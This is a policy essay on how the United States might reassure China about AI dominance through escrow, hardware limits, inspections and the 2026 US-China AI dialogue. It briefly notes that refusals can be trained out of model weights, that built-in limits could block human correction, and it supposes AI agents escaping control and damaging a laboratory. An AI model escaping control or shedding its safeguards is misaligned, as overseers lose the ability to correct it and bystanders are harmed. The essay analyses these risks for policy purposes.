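Restraint would leave the United States free to outcompete China in trade, science and diplomacy. It would rule out only "trampling", Patell and Guest's word for using AI to end another country's independence. It would therefore do little to reassure a government that mainly feared losing influence or disputed territory.

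### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to reassurance. The power shift problem is that penalties and incentives that matter today may not matter to a country with powerful AI. A $1 trillion penalty would be about 3% of annual US output now, but 0.3% if AI had made the economy ten times as large. The type shift problem is that new leaders, or new power, can change a state's intentions after it has signaled them.

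States usually make promises believable through costly signals, which are actions that burden the state in some way. The four kinds differ in when the burden falls and whether the state's later conduct affects it.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to mobilise troops |
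| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit held by a third party |

Sunk costs are a poor way to reassure a rival because an aggressive leader would accept them too. Suppose that dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 40 in a preventive attack. The rival will attack unless the leader makes a sacrifice, such as destroying some of its chips. A restrained leader would sacrifice up to 40 to avoid the attack, but an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 140, because it would also gain 100 from dominating its rival. The rival would therefore learn nothing from any sacrifice that a restrained leader would be willing to make. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

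A reducible cost lowers what the leader gains by breaking its word. In escrow, for example, an independent third party holds the leader's assets and keeps or destroys them if the leader tramples a rival. The table shows an aggressive leader's payoffs, assuming its rival does not attack.

| | Sunk cost of 30 | Escrow deposit of 30 | Escrow deposit of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It dominates its rival | 70 | 70 | −20 |
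| It keeps its promise | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| What it does | Dominates | Dominates | Keeps its promise |

The large deposit works even though it doesn't reveal what kind of leader the rival is facing, because both kinds would pay it and then keep their promise. It also helps with the type shift problem, since a leader that became aggressive later would still lose by attacking. But the deposit has to be worth more than domination, and powerful AI could make domination very valuable.

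A leading nation can also tie its hands by making a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. As with a deposit, this reassures rivals only if the nation would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. The damage would probably be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and a dominant country could ignore complaints from foreign governments.

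### Removing the option

The leader could also try to make itself unable to dominate its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For instance, American developers might build AI that could not design radically new weapons, or that would refuse to do so no matter who asked.

A guarantee of this kind would completely reassure a rival that believed it, but the technical problems are severe. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. An AI system that never worked on weapons might still make scientific discoveries that the armed forces could use, or help build a successor without the same limits. A system could in principle pass its limits on to every later generation, but people might then be unable to correct a mistake in them. That would be a serious drawback to reassuring China this way, because the ability to correct AI systems is one of the main protections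 against losing control of them.

### Measures that the United States could begin now

Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures. Each leaves China with something that it cannot easily check.

Diplomacy is the easiest form of reassurance to offer. Regular talks give China some evidence of American priorities, and officials can use them to renew assurances when governments change. Talks also let American officials find out whether China believes those assurances, which they might otherwise discover too late. But a government gives up nothing by making private assurances, and inspectors can't verify its intentions.

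The United States could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. It has already accepted this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Rivals could easily read a published specification, but it would be much harder for them to check that the armed forces' copy of the model follows it, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little further training.

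Limits built into hardware could be harder to remove. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms on AI chips that would restrict what the chips can be used for. Developing these mechanisms might take several years. China would then have to make sure that they had no hidden override and that the United States had no large stock of chips without them.

Institutional checks would make it harder for a leader to order the domination of rival nations. The US president could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, and agencies could limit who may use a model without its safeguards. Congress could demand more information about Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology. The defence secretary can now restrict reports on some of these programs to a few congressional leaders and their staff.

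Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike, though the wording of the requirement could leave gaps. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons that involved no soldiers and was over in a day. Covert action is another gap, because the president can limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders and sometimes delay it. American law is public, but Chinese officials cannot see whether a secret programme obeys it.

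The United States would give up little by adopting specifications and consultation rules, so they are worth having even if they persuade China only slightly. But they could backfire, because China might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that the Pentagon expects to have such weapons soon.

### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

If the risk of war became severe, the United States might consider stronger commitments. Computing power is a promising asset to place in escrow. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States tried to dominate a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

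China could count the chips in such a deposit, but it would also need to know how many remained in the United States. The deposit would have to grow, too. If American compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total, a fixed deposit that began as 20% of American compute would fall to 6% a year later. A country able to defeat China might also be able to take the chips back by force, if it did so before the host destroyed them.

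Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They would have to make up a large share of the American arsenal, or China would still fear the rest. Each side would also have reason to look for ways to deceive the system that determines whether an attack has occurred. A lock that disables a missile over certain territory would be easier to agree on, because it only has to determine where the missile is.

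Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by disabling something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a similar mechanism. If a party complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and they did return in September 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the countries enforcing the agreement. A dominant United States could more easily avoid its own penalty, for example by building new systems without the trigger.

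Patell and Guest concede that the US government is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

### Is restraint too weak, or too generous?

Hendrycks and Khoja object that no state could trust a rival with superintelligence. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it, even a combination of the available measures would probably fail to reassure it. But China only has to consider domination too unlikely to justify a war, which doesn't require complete trust in the United States.

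Suppose that being dominated would do China 100 units of harm and that attacking to prevent this would do it 40. Even if the attack were sure to succeed, it would be worthwhile only if China put the chance of domination above 40%. Suppose China sees a 60% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it to dominate China. Multiplying these gives about a 34% chance of domination, so China would wait rather than attack.

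If AI progress raised the first two figures to 90%, the overall chance would be 65%, and China would attack. Restraint would then need to bring the last figure down from 80% to below 49%. That is demanding, but far short of complete trust. The assurance may also be needed only until China catches up.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint benefits the United States itself, since even a war that it won would be extremely damaging. This is their answer to critics who will object to making any concessions to an adversary. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

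This is a good answer on sovereignty, but it is less convincing if China threatens war to demand more, such as an end to American support for Taiwan. A country that can bind itself may face pressure to do so on other matters, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that this problem is unsolved. The United States would also risk binding itself and then seeing China take the lead without a similar commitment. Mutual measures would reduce that risk, but the two countries would have to agree on them.

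### Other ways to weaken the motive for war

Restraint addresses only one of the beliefs behind a preventive attack. Other strategies address different ones.

| Strategy | Belief that it would weaken | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | The leader would use its power to end a rival's independence | Penalties matter less as the leader grows stronger |
| Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" | A sudden leap or a surprise attack could decide the contest | It assumes gradual progress |
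| AGI Rideout | The first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage | Defences can look like preparations for an attack |
| Balanced capabilities | One country will pull far ahead | The leader must give up much of its lead |
| Shared gains | Second place will bring ruin | The leader could stop sharing |
| No superintelligence | Someone will soon have the means to dominate | A country could cheat in secret |

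Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure and public services against AI-enabled attacks. Resilience is central to the plan because Mazarr wants an attacker to expect that the victim would survive and be able to retaliate in many ways.

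A Chinese promise not to attack would reassure the United States more than it reassured China, which would still fear American dominance. The promise could help China indirectly by giving American laboratories less reason for secrecy. But Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would make it harder for China to see how far the United States had advanced. His strategy suits the gradual path to superintelligence that he expects, with advances arriving at different times in different fields. If an intelligence recursion took only months, resilience would still help, but the promises would be under much more strain.

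The AGI Rideout strategy makes fewer assumptions about the pace of progress. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, and to keep its long-term options open. They draw inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could withstand an attack on its AI industry and counter new AI-enabled weapons would have less to fear from coming second.

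The United States could start building resilience without China's agreement, which is a major advantage over most of the alternatives. But American resilience mainly calms American fears. It might discourage a Chinese attack by making success less likely, yet China would still worry about what the United States could do to it. China would need to protect its own networks and nuclear forces to get through the transition too, so the United States might be safer if it let China build good defences. American countermeasures that seemed likely to protect the United States from retaliation could also alarm China, as missile defence alarmed Russia.

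Deliberately balancing capabilities would remove the expected shift in power. Hendrycks and colleagues favour this approach, and hardware limits might one day help to enforce it. But the leader could have to give up a great deal. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, cutting the ratio from about seven to one to two to one without making more chips would mean transferring nearly a quarter of America's compute to China. Slowing American growth would be less drastic, but it would revive the dispute over how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

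Sharing the gains from AI would make second place more acceptable to rivals while letting the leader stay ahead. Chips located in China, published model weights and medical discoveries would reassure China more than online access to an American model, because Washington could quickly withdraw that access. But chips and weights could also strengthen China's armed forces.

Katzke and Futerman propose that states refrain from building superintelligence. If every state complied, this would remove both the fear that a rival would become dominant and the fear that a rival would lose control of its AI, which no other strategy in the table does. It also needs the strongest verification, because a state that cheated undetected could gain everything the others had given up.

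### Why AI is hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two features to explain why states find some technologies much harder to control than others. The first is how easily an inspector can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If it is used throughout both, close inspection exposes other secrets.

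AI is difficult to verify through inspections for two reasons. The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or plan a cyberattack, so counting them doesn't show how they are used. An inspector who examined the software could learn how the leader trains its models, and might take home the discoveries that keep it ahead. This gives the leader the most to lose from inspections and the trailing nation the most to learn, whether or not anyone is cheating.

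According to Patell and Guest, an inspector would have to establish both that the AI systems the rival knows about lack dangerous abilities, or will not use them, and that no other highly capable systems exist. To rule out other such systems, inspectors might need to track large amounts of compute throughout the country.

A leading nation would find it harder every year to reassure its rivals through inspections. If algorithms keep becoming about six times more efficient each year, developers could match today's largest training run with 1% of the compute in about two and a half years (ln 100 / ln 6). Inspectors would then have to cover much smaller sites, including those of universities and ordinary businesses.

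Imperfect inspections can still be useful. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States has a secret project, and inspectors would find such a project half the time. If they find nothing, China should lower its estimate to about 18%. If inspectors would find it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 4%. The first result might be enough to prevent a panic. An agreement to give up superintelligence would probably need a result closer to the second, because each side's security would depend on the other's compliance.

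### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, where the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they planned the next round for November. ABC News' *China and the US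 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

President Xi said AI must develop under human control, while President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Unofficial contacts were more active. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers they share.

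On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

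Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

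This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It could reduce the risk that an automated system starts a war by mistake. It does much less to ease the fear of dominance, because a human could still order an attack with overwhelmingly superior weapons. It is also hard to verify, since outsiders cannot tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

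The incident channel addresses a different danger, that one country will mistake the other's accident for sabotage. If an American company's AI agents escaped control and damaged a Chinese laboratory, a prompt warning could help persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. But a saboteur might send the same warning, so Beijing would need a reason to believe it. If both sides regularly used the channel to report minor incidents, each would have a record to help it judge a warning about a serious one.

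Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten its restrictions on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

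By early December the two governments had begun to address accidents and misunderstandings, but had announced no limits on how either could use a decisive lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A modest next step would be to name the officials who would answer an alert and the kinds of incident that require one, which neither side would need inspectors to confirm.
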